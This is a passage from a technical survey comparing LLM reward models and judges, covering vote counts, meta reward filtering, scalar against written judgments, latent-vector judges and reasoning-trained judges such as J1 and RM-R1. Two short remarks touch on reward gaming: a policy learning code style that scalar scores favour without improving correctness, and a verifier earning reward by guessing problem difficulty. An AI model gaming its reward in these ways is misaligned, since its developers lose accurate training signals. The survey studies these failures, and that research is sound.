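DeepSeek-GRM's average was still rising at 32 votes, but voting didn't help on the pairs of coding answers in PPE Correctness. The model scored 50.1% on them with greedy decoding, 50.0% with eight votes and 49.9% with 32. Random guessing would score 50%. The model may have been guessing on every pair, or it may have been consistently right on half and consistently wrong on the other half. More votes wouldn't help in either case.

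Yi Liu's method lets a developer check for room to improve by sampling only two judgments of each case in a set with known answers. If cases with exactly one right judgment are more than twice as common as cases with two wrong ones, three votes are guaranteed to beat one on average. Voting can also help when this condition isn't met. In the example above, 35% of pairs would get one right judgment and 17.5% would get none, which just misses the condition, yet three votes still add 4.2 points. Yi Liu tested the method on tasks such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, but not on judges of AI responses.

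In more recent results for judges, the gains from more votes also level off early. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) tested an 8B judge that outputs a verdict with no written reasoning. Five votes raised its accuracy on precise instruction following from 35.94% to 41.56%, but added only 0.22 points on deliberately tricky chat. Going from five votes to nine lowered its accuracy in three of the four areas tested. Another judge, built on the same base model but writing out an evaluation, gained 0.70 points on the tricky chat from five votes. The researchers argue that a judge with no written evaluation loses the benefit of sampling different lines of reasoning.

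### Summed scores are not quite majority votes

The one-half rule applies to majority votes, but DeepSeek-GRM adds scores. Like the generative verifiers' averaged probabilities, these sums reflect how strongly each judgment favors a response, as well as which response it favors.

When scores are summed over many judgments, the average gap between the two responses' scores decides the result. Suppose a judge prefers the right response 40% of the time, by four points, and the wrong one 60% of the time, by one point. The average gap is 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 = 1 point in favor of the right response, so summing enough judgments will pick the right response, while a majority vote will pick the wrong one. Summing can also fail where a majority vote would succeed, if the judge's occasional mistakes are extreme. Accuracy still has a ceiling, which with summing is the share of pairs where the right response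 has the higher average score.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, provide evidence that such gradations carry information. They compared taking a judge's most probable score with averaging all possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons, partly because it could separate responses whose most probable scores tied. When GPT-4o scored responses from 1 to 9 without written reasoning, its most probable scores tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs. On those pairs, the averages were 72% accurate.

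That experiment averaged over token probabilities within one judgment, so it is only indirect evidence about summing separate critiques, but it does suggest why separate critiques are necessary. When Wang and colleagues had a judge reason before scoring, its score probabilities usually became more concentrated, because it had already committed to one line of argument. The probabilities after one critique therefore give little information about the score a different critique would have led to.

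DeepSeek-GRM's results on single responses are also consistent with this. On ReaLMistake, a benchmark for detecting errors in one response at a time, eight votes raised its score from 72.2 to 74.4. This score is the chance that a randomly chosen correct response is rated higher than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting half, so a finer scale can raise it by breaking ties.

### A scalar model picks which judgments to count

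Plain voting counts every judgment, including ones based on a poor principle or a false claim. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a meta reward model to predict whether a judgment is correct. It takes the request, the responses and the written judgment as input. It is a scalar model built on Gemma-2-27B, the same base model as DeepSeek-GRM.

A judgment counted as correct in training if it gave the best response a higher score than every other response. If the meta model gives a judgment a probability p of being correct, its loss is −ln p when the judgment is correct and −ln(1 − p) when it is not. Some training judgments came from DeepSeek-GRM, so that the meta model would learn from the kinds of mistakes it would later need to detect. At inference, the system samples k judgments, keeps the half with the highest meta scores, and adds up the response scores from only those.

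The three judgments of the two number-sequence functions described earlier illustrate how the filter works. The first, a tie, got a meta score of −15.78. The other two, which preferred the correct function, got 1.31 and 1.67. If these numbers are log-odds, as the loss suggests, they correspond to probabilities of nearly 0%, 79% and 84%.

Filtering can exceed the ceiling on voting because it changes q, the share of judgments that are right. On a hard pair where only 30% of judgments are right, adding votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Suppose the meta model keeps right judgments three times as often as wrong ones. The share of right judgments among those it keeps is then 0.3 × 3 / (0.3 × 3 + 0.7) = 56%, so adding votes now helps. Filtering can't help if every sampled judgment is wrong.

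With the meta model, the average rose to 72.0 for eight judgments and 72.8 for 32. The score for 32 judgments is 2.9 points above greedy decoding. Plain voting accounts for 1.1 of those points, and adding the meta model accounts for the other 1.8.

Liu and colleagues also varied how many of the 32 judgments it kept:

| Judgments kept | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average of all four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
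| All 32, no meta model | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| Best 16 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |
| Best 8 | 64.7 | 69.1 | 72.7 |
| Best 1 | 65.2 | 65.2 | 71.5 |

Keeping only the judgment that a scalar model rated highest scored 71.5, half a point more than a vote of all 32. The final choice therefore depended on a scalar model, although the system was meant to show the strength of written judgments.

As the meta model gained influence, DeepSeek-GRM's score in the table rose on PPE Correctness and fell on RMB. Relying on a single pick brought both scores closer to those of an ordinary Bradley-Terry model from the same paper, which scored 66.7 on PPE Correctness and 57.9 on RMB. The meta model reads the responses as well as the critique, so it may partly be ranking the responses itself and selecting judgments that match its ranking. The published scores cannot rule this out.

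Most of the gain on PPE Correctness came from instruction following, where keeping the best half of 32 judgments raised accuracy from 61.0% to 70.4%. Mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge each gained between 0.6 and 2.6 points. With only eight judgments, this filter lowered the RMB score from 69.5 to 68.8.

A filter trained once can also become outdated if the judge keeps learning and starts to make different mistakes. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses a scalar meta model too, but keeps updating it while the judge is trained with reinforcement learning.

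### Sampling compared with a larger model

Liu and colleagues claim that sampling more judgments can improve results more than using a larger model. Their main evidence is from RewardBench, where the 27B model scored 88.5 with 32 votes and a 671B model scored 88.4 with one greedy judgment. With the meta model and eight judgments, the 27B model scored 89.8.

However, the models were trained very differently. The 27B model learned from about 186,000 filtered judgments and then went through reinforcement learning on 237,000 examples. Because of limited resources, the models above 27B learned from only 50,000 filtered judgments and had no reinforcement learning. This probably explains why the 236B model scored 85.3, while a single greedy judgment from the 27B model scored 86.0.

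The fairest available comparison uses the 27B model before reinforcement learning. It scored 84.5 with greedy decoding and 85.3 with eight votes, still 3.1 points below the 671B model, even though the 27B model had seen more examples of judging. Reinforcement learning raised the 27B model's greedy score by 1.5 points. A similar gain would take the 671B model to 89.9, above the 27B model's score with 32 plain votes, but nobody knows whether the larger model would gain as much.

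Sampling did not save computation either. The 671B model is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of the network for each token. DeepSeek-V3, the model it is based on, uses about 37 billion parameters per token, while the 27B model uses all of its parameters. The number of calculations needed to write a token is roughly proportional to the parameters in use. If all judgments are equally long, and leaving out the cost of reading the request and responses, the comparison looks like this:

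| Judge | Calculations, relative to the 671B model | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| 671B, greedy | 1 | 88.4 |
| 27B, greedy | 0.7 | 86.0 |
| 27B, 8 votes | 5.8 | 87.7 |
| 27B, 32 votes | 23 | 88.5 |
| 27B, 8 judgments with the meta model | About 12 | 89.8 |

The last estimate assumes that the meta model needs about as much computation to read a judgment as DeepSeek-GRM needs to write it. By this estimate, the smaller model used 23 times as much computation to match the larger one.

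Sampling the 27B model repeatedly takes about one twenty-fifth of the memory needed to run the full 671B model, since all of the larger model's parameters must be available even though each token uses only some of them. A team without enough hardware for the larger model could therefore still use the smaller one. The samples can also run in parallel, so Liu and colleagues expect eight judgments to take little longer than one.

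The comparison covers only RewardBench, the benchmark on which voting helped DeepSeek-GRM most. It also treats sampling and size as alternatives, although a developer could sample several judgments from the larger model.

### One long judgment instead of many

Liu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, which writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers but had no special training as a judge. Because running it took so much time and compute, they used only 300 examples from RewardBench. It averaged 84.9, below both the 27B and 236B models, while writing far more text. They concluded that long reasoning does not significantly improve general-purpose reward models.

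The evidence is too thin for that conclusion. With 300 examples, chance alone could move the average by about four points in either direction, which is more than the gap to any of the models they compared. The average also hides large differences between categories:

| RewardBench category | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-GRM-27B, greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.1 | 94.1 |
| Tricky chat | 73.7 | 78.3 |
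| Safety | 73.3 | 88.0 |
| Reasoning | 95.6 | 83.8 |

DeepSeek-R1 scored almost 12 points higher on reasoning and almost 15 points lower on safety. Long reasoning seems to have helped where the judge had to check an argument, and the safety score may be low because DeepSeek-R1 wasn't trained as a judge. Later results make that explanation more plausible. *ReasonGRM* (2025) lists a score of 90.9 for RM-R1, a 32B judge trained to reason before its verdict, with 96.8 on reasoning and 91.1 on safety.

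## 2025 to 2026: Scalar scores and written judgments compared

Writing a judgment takes more computation than outputting a number, so it ought to make a judge more accurate. A fair test needs models that differ only in what they output. Liu and colleagues came close in April 2025 by training DeepSeek-GRM and two scalar models from the same base model, Gemma-2-27B, on compatible data. DeepSeek-BTRM, trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, scores each response separately, while DeepSeek-PairRM compares responses two at a time. The comparison also includes the CLoud and LLM-as-a-Judge models from their voting experiments.

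### Five judges built on the same model

These are the scores for one judgment, with greedy decoding for the models that write text:

| Model | Type | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-BTRM | Scalar | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-PairRM | Scalar | 87.1 | 65.8 | 64.8 | 58.2 | 69.0 |
| CLoud | Semi-scalar | 82.0 | 67.1 | 62.4 | 63.4 | 68.7 |
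| LLM-as-a-Judge | Generative | 83.4 | 64.2 | 58.8 | 64.8 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM | Generative | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |

The averages are within about two points of each other, but the models' ranking depends on the benchmark. On PPE Correctness, the two scalar models score highest, followed by the semi-scalar model and then the two generative models. On RMB, the order is nearly reversed.

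The differences are larger on some parts of these benchmarks. DeepSeek-BTRM was right on 68.8% of PPE's pairs of coding answers, compared with 50.1% for DeepSeek-GRM. DeepSeek-GRM did better on RMB's lists of several responses to harmful or sensitive requests, scoring 57.0% to DeepSeek-BTRM's 33.6%.

More compute only partly closed the gap on PPE Correctness. With 32 judgments and the meta reward model, DeepSeek-GRM still scored 3.5 points below the scalar model, which writes no judgments.

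The generative models' lead on RMB may come partly from its GPT-4 labels. DeepSeek-BTRM did better than DeepSeek-GRM on both parts of PPE, whose labels don't come from a language model.

### Where each model gets its information

Suppose a coding problem asks for a function that lists the whole numbers from 1 to n, and one of two candidate functions stops at n − 1. A generative judge has to work out in writing where each loop ends. If it gets this wrong, its critique will favor the wrong function, and so will the scores based on that critique.

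A scalar model doesn't have to explain its scores, and can use any features of the text that help separate chosen answers from rejected ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that scalar models may pick up hidden features of the request and response, whereas generative models need stronger reasoning to check a response thoroughly.

Those features could include real signs of a bug, such as a loop with the wrong limit, or habits of style that happen to go with correct code. An accuracy of 68.8% is compatible with either. The difference matters once a policy is trained against the scores, because the policy can learn the style without writing better code.

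For harmful requests, the relevant knowledge is easier to put into words. A judge can write that a question about self-harm calls for care and then check whether each response shows it, whereas a scalar model can only learn this from its preference pairs. This would explain the reversal on RMB, although the benchmark scores alone can't confirm it.

### Judging with the correct answer supplied

When Liu and colleagues also gave DeepSeek-GRM the correct answer to each problem in PPE Correctness, its accuracy rose from 59.8% to 91.6%. So the model can usually tell whether a response matches a known answer, but it is weaker at working out the right answer itself or finding the flaw in a wrong one.

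This result shows that a written judge could be useful for training on checkable problems. A simple rule may fail to recognize a correct answer in an unexpected format, but a judge can compare that answer with the reference. The result doesn't establish that the generative model is better than the scalar model, which scored 66.7% without a reference answer to consult.

When no reference exists, a judge can write its own, but it will sometimes get that wrong. Suppose it solves 60% of problems, judges with 91.6% accuracy when its reference is right, and guesses when its reference is wrong. Its overall accuracy would be

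0.6 × 91.6% + 0.4 × 50% = about 75%.

The real figure could be lower, because a wrong reference may match the wrong response and lead the judge to choose it. In *JudgeBench*, the GPT-4o judge that wrote its own references scored barely above chance in its weakest category.

### Two totals that may be swapped

The published RewardBench totals for the two scalar models don't match their category scores, and this affects the ranking. A RewardBench total is the average of four category scores. In the paper's detailed table, those scores average 87.1 for DeepSeek-BTRM and 81.7 for DeepSeek-PairRM, but the printed totals are 81.7 for BTRM and 87.1 for PairRM. The main table repeats the printed totals.

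Either the totals or the category scores are in the wrong rows. If the category scores are right, the overall averages change as follows:

| Model | Average as printed | Average with the totals swapped |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-BTRM | 68.6 | 70.0 |
| DeepSeek-PairRM | 69.0 | 67.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, greedy | 69.9 | 69.9 |

DeepSeek-BTRM's scalar score would then match a single written judgment from DeepSeek-GRM overall and beat it on three of the four benchmarks, all except RMB. With 32 votes, DeepSeek-GRM would still lead at 71.0, but by one point instead of 2.4.

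### Do written judgments help with unfamiliar data?

One argument for generative models is that they should cope better with text unlike their training data. Pan and colleagues explain that any reward model faces this problem because it learns from a tiny fraction of possible responses. A vocabulary of V tokens allows V^H responses of H tokens, which is 10^500 for a vocabulary of 100,000 and a response of only 100 tokens. Small changes in wording can also noticeably change a reward model's score.

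A scalar model has to judge each new text by generalizing from labeled pairs, while a generative model can also apply general knowledge its base model acquired before any training as a judge. The clearest evidence that this helps is still the 2024 experiment by Mahan and colleagues, in which the scalar model did worse than guessing on unfamiliar reasoning problems.

However, the models in that test learned from a narrow dataset. Among models trained on the broader UltraFeedback dataset, those that wrote out their reasoning led by only three points on RewardBench. In the DeepSeek comparison, the generative model led both scalar models by a large margin only on RMB.

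Writing out its judgments may protect a reward model against narrow training data, and broad data may give a scalar model much of the same protection. Testing this properly would mean training both types on the same pairs, widening the range of those pairs in steps, and measuring the gap between them at each step. The existing results only hint at this pattern because they come from different base models, datasets and training methods.

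### A matched test from 2026

Comparing judges from different research groups can be misleading, because the base model strongly affects scores. *Judging in Latent Space*, published in October 2026, includes scores for two 7B versions of the judge RM-R1. The version built on Qwen-2.5-Instruct averaged 66.4 over eight test sets, while the one built on a DeepSeek model averaged 58.6. This 7.8-point gap is far larger than the difference between the best scalar and generative averages in the DeepSeek comparison.

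The same researchers also ran a matched test of what written assessment adds, training two judges from the base model Qwen3-8B on data from the public OpenRubrics dataset. Both judges received the request, two responses, and a rubric that another model had written in advance. Rubric-RM assessed each response against the rubric in writing before naming the better one, while DirectJudge only named the better one.

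DirectJudge reads both responses together and outputs a one-word verdict, so it isn't a scalar reward model. But like a scalar model, it writes nothing before its verdict, so the test isolates the effect of the written evaluation.

The researchers used two categories from RewardBench, ordinary chat and deliberately tricky chat, and two from RewardBench 2. Of the latter, Precise IF tests whether a response follows exact instructions, and Focus tests whether it stays on topic. RewardBench 2 sets one good response against three worse ones, so a score below 50% can still be well above guessing. Averaging the four scores gives:

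| Judge | 1 vote | 5 votes | 9 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectJudge, no written evaluation | 69.8 | 71.8 | 71.5 |
| Rubric-RM, written evaluation | 67.4 | 72.1 | 72.6 |

With one judgment, writing the evaluation made the judge less accurate on average. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points on tricky chat but fell by four on precise instructions and by more than seven on staying on topic (Focus). With nine votes, Rubric-RM was ahead by about one point. It led clearly on tricky chat and precise instructions but still trailed by four points on Focus.

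Even that comparison favors the written judge. DirectJudge writes nothing before its verdict, so its probability of choosing each response is fixed. As votes are added, the majority would converge on the more probable response, which is the one greedy decoding would choose. DirectJudge may therefore be able to gain the same two points from a single greedy verdict as it did from five votes. Rubric-RM can't replace voting in this way, because each new evaluation it writes can lead to a different verdict.

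These results cover one base model and one training set, and the researchers trained both judges by imitation. Reinforcement learning might teach a judge to write evaluations that improve its verdicts more.

### What each judgment costs

A scalar model scores a text in one pass through the network, while a generative judge needs another pass for every token it writes. In *Judging in Latent Space*, the input averaged 914 tokens on the two chat categories, and Rubric-RM wrote 582 to 721 tokens per judgment, depending on the test.

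Take 660 tokens as typical, and suppose that the system reads the input once and reuses it for all k judgments. If the amount of computation is proportional to the number of tokens, the cost compared with only reading the input is

(914 + 660k) / 914.

Writing one judgment takes 1.7 times as much compute as reading alone, writing five takes 4.6 times as much, and writing 32 takes 24 times as much. A single judgment would take 4.3 times as much if the judge reasoned for 3,000 tokens before its verdict.

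The delay grows by more than these ratios because a language model can process its input tokens in parallel but has to write its output tokens one after another. Running several judgments at the same time shortens the delay without reducing the computation.

Rubric-RM took 540 seconds on eight GPUs to make 716 comparisons with five votes each, or about 0.75 seconds per comparison. The training run in *DeepSeekMath* needed over nine million scores. If each score took as long as one of these comparisons, scoring alone would occupy the eight GPUs for about 80 days. A large developer would use more GPUs and perhaps fewer votes, but the judge would still use hardware that could otherwise run the policy.

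### LatentGRM replaces the written evaluation with vectors

The main proposal in *Judging in Latent Space* is to keep the intermediate steps of a written evaluation but make them much shorter. A language model normally feeds each token it has written back in as the next input, in the form of a list of numbers called an embedding. LatentGRM doesn't choose a token. It takes the ten most probable ones and feeds back a blend of their embeddings:

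z = p₁E₁ + p₂E₂ + … + p₁₀E₁₀,

where E₁ to E₁₀ are the embeddings and p₁ to p₁₀ are their probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1. If the model gave "correct" 60%, "right" 30% and "valid" 10%, the next input would be 0.6 of the first embedding, 0.3 of the second and 0.1 of the third. Through training, one such blend comes to stand for about eight tokens of written evaluation.

The researchers trained the model as follows:

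1. They divided each written evaluation in the training data into chunks averaging eight tokens, placing the cuts at the ends of sentences, clauses or criteria where possible. An average evaluation of 773 tokens became 97 chunks.
2. One network, the encoder, read the evaluation up to each cut and produced a blend. A second network, the decoder, had to reconstruct the rest of the evaluation and the verdict from the blends so far. This trained the encoder to keep the information that later steps needed.
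3. The decoder then became the judge. Without seeing the written evaluation, it learned to predict the encoder's blends one after another and then give the verdict.

The loss in the last step is the average KL divergence between the encoder's blends and the judge's predictions, plus the usual text-prediction loss on the verdict. Random noise in the weights of each blend makes the judge's runs differ, so voting remains possible.

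With five votes, the average over the four categories was 1.8 points lower when the cuts came after every eighth token, regardless of meaning.

LatentGRM and Rubric-RM used the same base model and training records. With five votes, they compare as follows:

| Test | Tokens written by Rubric-RM | Blends used by LatentGRM | LatentGRM's speedup | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
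| Chat | 660 | 74 | 6.15× | −1.9 |
| Tricky chat | 582 | 64 | 6.11× | +2.5 |
| Precise IF | 721 | 79 | 6.40× | −1.6 |
| Focus | 695 | 75 | 6.95× | +6.4 |

The judge took about one-ninth as many steps but ran only six to seven times faster, because it still had to read the full input. A blend takes about as long to produce as a token, so the judge saves time only because it needs fewer blends than tokens. The timings also exclude writing the rubrics, which a developer would have to do for every new request.

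Over all eight test sets, LatentGRM averaged 69.0 and Rubric-RM 68.1. Nearly all of that difference comes from Focus, since their averages on the other seven sets were within 0.1 points of each other. DirectJudge also scored far above Rubric-RM on Focus, so LatentGRM's gain there may come more from avoiding written text than from the blends.

DirectJudge skips the intermediate steps entirely, so it is also the tougher baseline for LatentGRM when compute is taken into account. Over the four categories in the table, LatentGRM's average was 0.6 points higher than DirectJudge's with one vote and 1.7 points higher with five. That is a modest gain for the extra steps and more complicated training, though on tricky chat the lead with five votes was 5.6 points.

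### Recovering the text that LatentGRM leaves out

A developer can't read or dispute a sequence of blended embeddings. The researchers first checked whether the blends reflect the rubric at all. For each of 398 pairs, they rewrote one criterion in the rubric to favor a particular response. For a question about who created Superman, for example, they replaced a criterion for conciseness with one for rich detail.

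The change multiplied the odds of choosing the favored response by about 98 on average. The researchers then restored the original rubric but supplied the blends the model had produced under the edited one. This still multiplied the odds by about 16, enough to turn an even choice into a 94% preference. Rewording the criterion without changing its meaning had much less effect. The blends therefore carry information about the criteria that influences the verdict.

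The researchers trained a separate model, the Latent Trace Interpreter, to turn the blends back into text. It receives the request, rubric, responses and blends, and writes an evaluation. On test records whose criteria were all labeled "met", "partial" or "not met", it recovered every label in 94% of cases. A version that didn't receive the blends did so in 19%.

That test used blends that the encoder had made from existing written evaluations. It shows how much text survives compression, but not whether the text can explain a verdict that LatentGRM reached by itself. The version without blends also produced text that overlapped heavily with the original evaluations, yet it got many of the labels wrong, so fluent wording isn't a reliable sign of accuracy.

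A second experiment tested whether the recovered text is useful by having a language model revise 240 answers without access to the rubric. With no feedback, 34% of the revisions met every criterion, compared with 57% with Rubric-RM's written evaluations and 58% with the interpreter's text. This is good evidence that the text can guide revisions, but weaker evidence that it describes LatentGRM's judgment, because the interpreter had access to the rubric and the responses and may have supplied some of the useful criticism itself.

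## January 2025 to 2026: Judges trained to reason at length

A judge can use more compute in parallel, by sampling many short, independent judgments, or sequentially, by writing one long chain of reasoning in which each step builds on earlier ones. A long chain gives it room to solve the problem itself, check an answer line by line, or backtrack after finding a mistake in its reasoning. Voting makes a judge worse on pairs it usually gets wrong, but longer reasoning could help on those pairs because it changes how often a single judgment is right.

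Liu and colleagues had seen little benefit from long reasoning in DeepSeek-R1, but several groups were already training judges specifically to reason.

### Planning the evaluation before reading the answers

Meta's EvalPlanner first writes a plan for evaluating the answers, then carries it out (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*). For the training data, a model wrote each plan from the request alone, so that the plan could not favor either answer. The model then read both answers and followed the plan to choose between them.

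In one example, the request is to extract only the name and type of a place from a description of a French pub called The Phoenix. The plan is to check that both items are present and correct, and that nothing else has been added. One answer also gives the location and price, so the judge picks the other. However, the plan lists "French pub" as the correct type, and the judge also faults both answers for writing only "pub".

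The training pairs required no human preference labels. For 17,588 requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the worse answer was a model's response to a deliberately altered version of the request. For 4,141 problems from MATH, it was a solution with the wrong result. The judge wrote five plans for evaluating each pair and carried out each plan eight times, four times with the answers in each order. DPO then trained the judge to favor the reasoning that led to correct verdicts.

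Two rounds of DPO raised Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's score on RewardBench from 84.0 to 93.9. The second round used new reasoning written by the model from the first round. A single round with the same number of pairs reached 92.5.

A smaller experiment, with 2,500 mathematics problems as training data, helps to show where the gain came from:

| Judge | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, before training | 84.0 |
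| Trained to give only a verdict | 86.2 |
| Trained to imitate correct plans and executions | 86.8 |
| The same, followed by DPO | 90.5 |

Training a judge to imitate written reasoning raised its score by only 0.6 points over training on verdicts alone. DPO added another 3.7 points, which fits what Mahan and colleagues found in 2024. But the experiment did not include a verdict-only judge trained with DPO, so some of that gain may come from learning from mistakes rather than from reasoning.

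Among judges trained only by imitation, those free to write any kind of plan scored 86.8, while those whose plans had to be a list of criteria scored 83.9, about the same as the original model.

### Reinforcement learning on the same data

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) kept EvalPlanner's synthetic pairs but replaced DPO with GRPO. The judge writes five judgments of each pair, and each earns a reward of 1 if its verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, regardless of the reasoning. The judges were prompted to write criteria and, where helpful, their own reference answer. After training, they did both and also rechecked their conclusions.

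The table compares judges built on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with the much larger DeepSeek-R1. RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices small errors in content and ignores differences in style. The JudgeBench column counts a pair as correct only if the judge is right with the two responses shown in either order, so random guessing would score about 25%.

| Judge | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
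|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 65.9 | 65.7 | 85.4 | 69.5 | 48.6 |
| The same size of Llama, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 66.1 | 71.1 | 86.9 | 80.8 | 46.0 |
| EvalPlanner | 65.6 | 70.2 | 93.8 | 82.1 | 56.6 |
| J1 | 66.3 | 72.9 | 93.3 | 82.7 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.0 | 76.5 | 90.6 | 88.6 | 68.9 |

J1 improved on the original Llama by 7.2 points on PPE Correctness but by only 0.4 on PPE Preference. At this size, learning to reason helped much more with judging checkable answers than with predicting people's votes. The 8B version gained about four points on each benchmark.

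J1 also scored higher in every column than the Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which had been trained on 800,000 long chains of thought but not as a judge. The reasoning of J1's 8B judges typically settled at about 500 tokens, no longer than many ordinary written judgments. Training a judge on its verdicts seems to have mattered more than teaching it to write at length.

DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 90.6 on RewardBench, compared with 84.9 on the 300 examples that Liu and colleagues used. Its safety score was 86.4, compared with 73.3 on those examples. Whatever the reason, the earlier result understated how well a general reasoning model can judge.

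Whitehouse and colleagues also compare J1 with DeepSeek-GRM. J1 scored 69.6 over the two parts of PPE and DeepSeek-GRM scored 62.2. They attribute the gap to their training method and data. However, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 65.8 before they trained it, so about half of the gap comes from starting with a stronger model.

### Rewarding verdicts that survive a swap

A judge that always chooses the first answer is right in one of the two orders, so it earns half of the maximum reward under ordinary training. To discourage this, Whitehouse and colleagues tried rewarding a judge only when its verdict is right in both orders. They also trained a pointwise judge, which reads one answer at a time and scores it from 0 to 10. This judge can't be biased by answer order, but it can give both answers the same score.

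On PPE Correctness, the 8B judges performed as follows:

| Training | Right in both orders | Changed its verdict, or tied |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, each pair in one order | 38.3% | 36.7% |
| Pairwise, each pair in both orders | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| Pairwise, with the consistency reward | 43.9% | 28.7% |
| Pointwise | 53.8% | 9.4% |

Training the judge on both orders of the answers made little difference on this benchmark until a consistency reward was added, which depended on both verdicts. Even then, more than a quarter of the verdicts changed when the answers switched places. Accuracy in a single order fell from 59.2% to 58.4%. J1's main published scores for the 8B model match those of the version trained without the consistency reward.

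### A rubric for conversation, a solution for mathematics

Knowing the answer to a mathematics problem helps a judge assess responses, but a request for personal advice may have no correct answer. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds this distinction into the judge's instructions. The judge first labels a request as "reasoning" or "chat". For reasoning, it solves the problem and compares both answers with its solution. For chat, which includes safety questions, it writes a weighted rubric, justifies the weights and then applies the rubric.

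When a user asks about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, for example, RM-R1 gives accuracy a weight of 40%, comprehensiveness 30%, clarity 20% and helpfulness 10%. Its verdict matches the reference label, but it rejects the other answer partly for listing vision loss, which RM-R1 describes as untypical of the disease. That reason is doubtful, because sickle-cell disease can damage the retina and cause vision loss.

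Chen and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-Instruct models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They first trained the models to imitate about 8,700 judgments written by stronger models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were given the right verdict and had to justify it. They then trained the models with GRPO on general, coding and mathematics preference pairs, with a reward of +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

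The 32B version of RM-R1 averaged 81.2 over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB. The best scalar model in the comparison, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 78.8, although it led on RewardBench by 3.7 points. The 7B version of RM-R1 averaged 73.9, below the 77.5 of an 8B scalar model. The relative gain from RM-R1's training grew with model size.

They added the parts of the method one at a time to the 32B model and measured its RewardBench score:

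| Version | Score | Gain from this step |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 85.8 | |
| Reinforcement learning | 89.5 | +3.7 |
| Rubrics or solutions before the verdict | 90.1 | +0.6 |
| Sorting requests into chat and reasoning | 90.8 | +0.7 |
| Imitation before reinforcement learning | 91.4 | +0.6 |

Reinforcement learning accounted for about two-thirds of the total gain. Telling the judge to write rubrics or solutions added much less, although a judge trained with reinforcement learning may already do some of this without being told.

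Another experiment better isolates the effect of written reasoning. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of the 32B model on the same set of about 9,000 pairs, one on verdicts alone and the other on full judgments that included reasoning. The copy that wrote its reasoning scored 0.2 points higher on RewardBench, 1.5 on RM-Bench and 5.1 on RMB. Most of the gain was on RMB, where the labels come from GPT-4. Imitating judgments by other strong language models may have taught the judge some preferences that those models share with GPT-4.

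Chen and colleagues also trained five versions of a 14B judge with reasoning limits of 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, and average accuracy rose with the limit. Because they trained a separate judge for each limit, the result doesn't show how raising the limit on an existing judge would affect its accuracy. The base model was also used to reasoning at length, so the 512-token limit may have hurt accuracy by forcing it to stop early.

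### What voting adds to a judge that reasons

J1 provides a test of voting on judges that already reason, with greedy decoding as the baseline. Whitehouse and colleagues took a majority vote of 32 pairwise verdicts, and averaged 32 scores for the pointwise judges. These are the results on PPE Correctness:

| Judge | Greedy decoding | One random sample | 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, 8B | 59.2 | | 61.9 |
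| Pairwise, 70B | 72.9 | | 73.7 |
| Pointwise, 8B | 53.8 | 55.8 | 60.7 |
| Pointwise, 70B | 65.0 | 64.9 | 74.8 |

The 70B pairwise judge gained 0.8 points when it generated 32 times as much text. On PPE Preference, voting added 0.3 points for the 8B pairwise judge and 0.7 for the 70B. DeepSeek-GRM's gains from 32 votes over greedy decoding were similar.

The pointwise judges gained much more, almost ten points at 70B. Most of this gain seems to come from breaking ties. With greedy decoding, the 70B judge gave both answers the same score on 13.7% of pairs, and each tie counted as an error. Breaking the ties with a coin flip would have been right about half the time, raising the score from 65.0 to about 71.9 without extra inference. Averaging 32 scores therefore added about three points beyond that, or about two for the 8B judge by the same calculation.

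On PPE's pairs of coding answers, where DeepSeek-GRM had done no better than chance, the 70B pointwise judge reached 81.9% by averaging its scores over 32 samples. The scalar model DeepSeek-BTRM had scored 68.8%, though with a base model less than half the size. A judge that writes out its evaluations can evidently be good at comparing code, but this one needed the averaging, since it scored only 55.7% from a single random sample.

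### Checking solutions to mathematics problems

The largest reported gains from reasoning come from mathematics. In *Heimdall*, Shi and Jin (2025) trained a model at ByteDance to read one solution to a competition problem and decide whether its final answer is correct. They used PPO, with a reward of 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B generated 16 solutions to each training problem.

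The researchers dropped problems that this model always solved or never solved, because a verifier could earn its reward on these problems by estimating their difficulty instead of checking the solutions. Training without this filter gave lower accuracy.

Heimdall learned to check solutions in two directions. One problem involved a sequence of fractions that starts at 25/11, with each term depending on the one before. The solution gave rules for the numerators and denominators. Heimdall first derived the rules itself, then tested them on numbers from the sequence.

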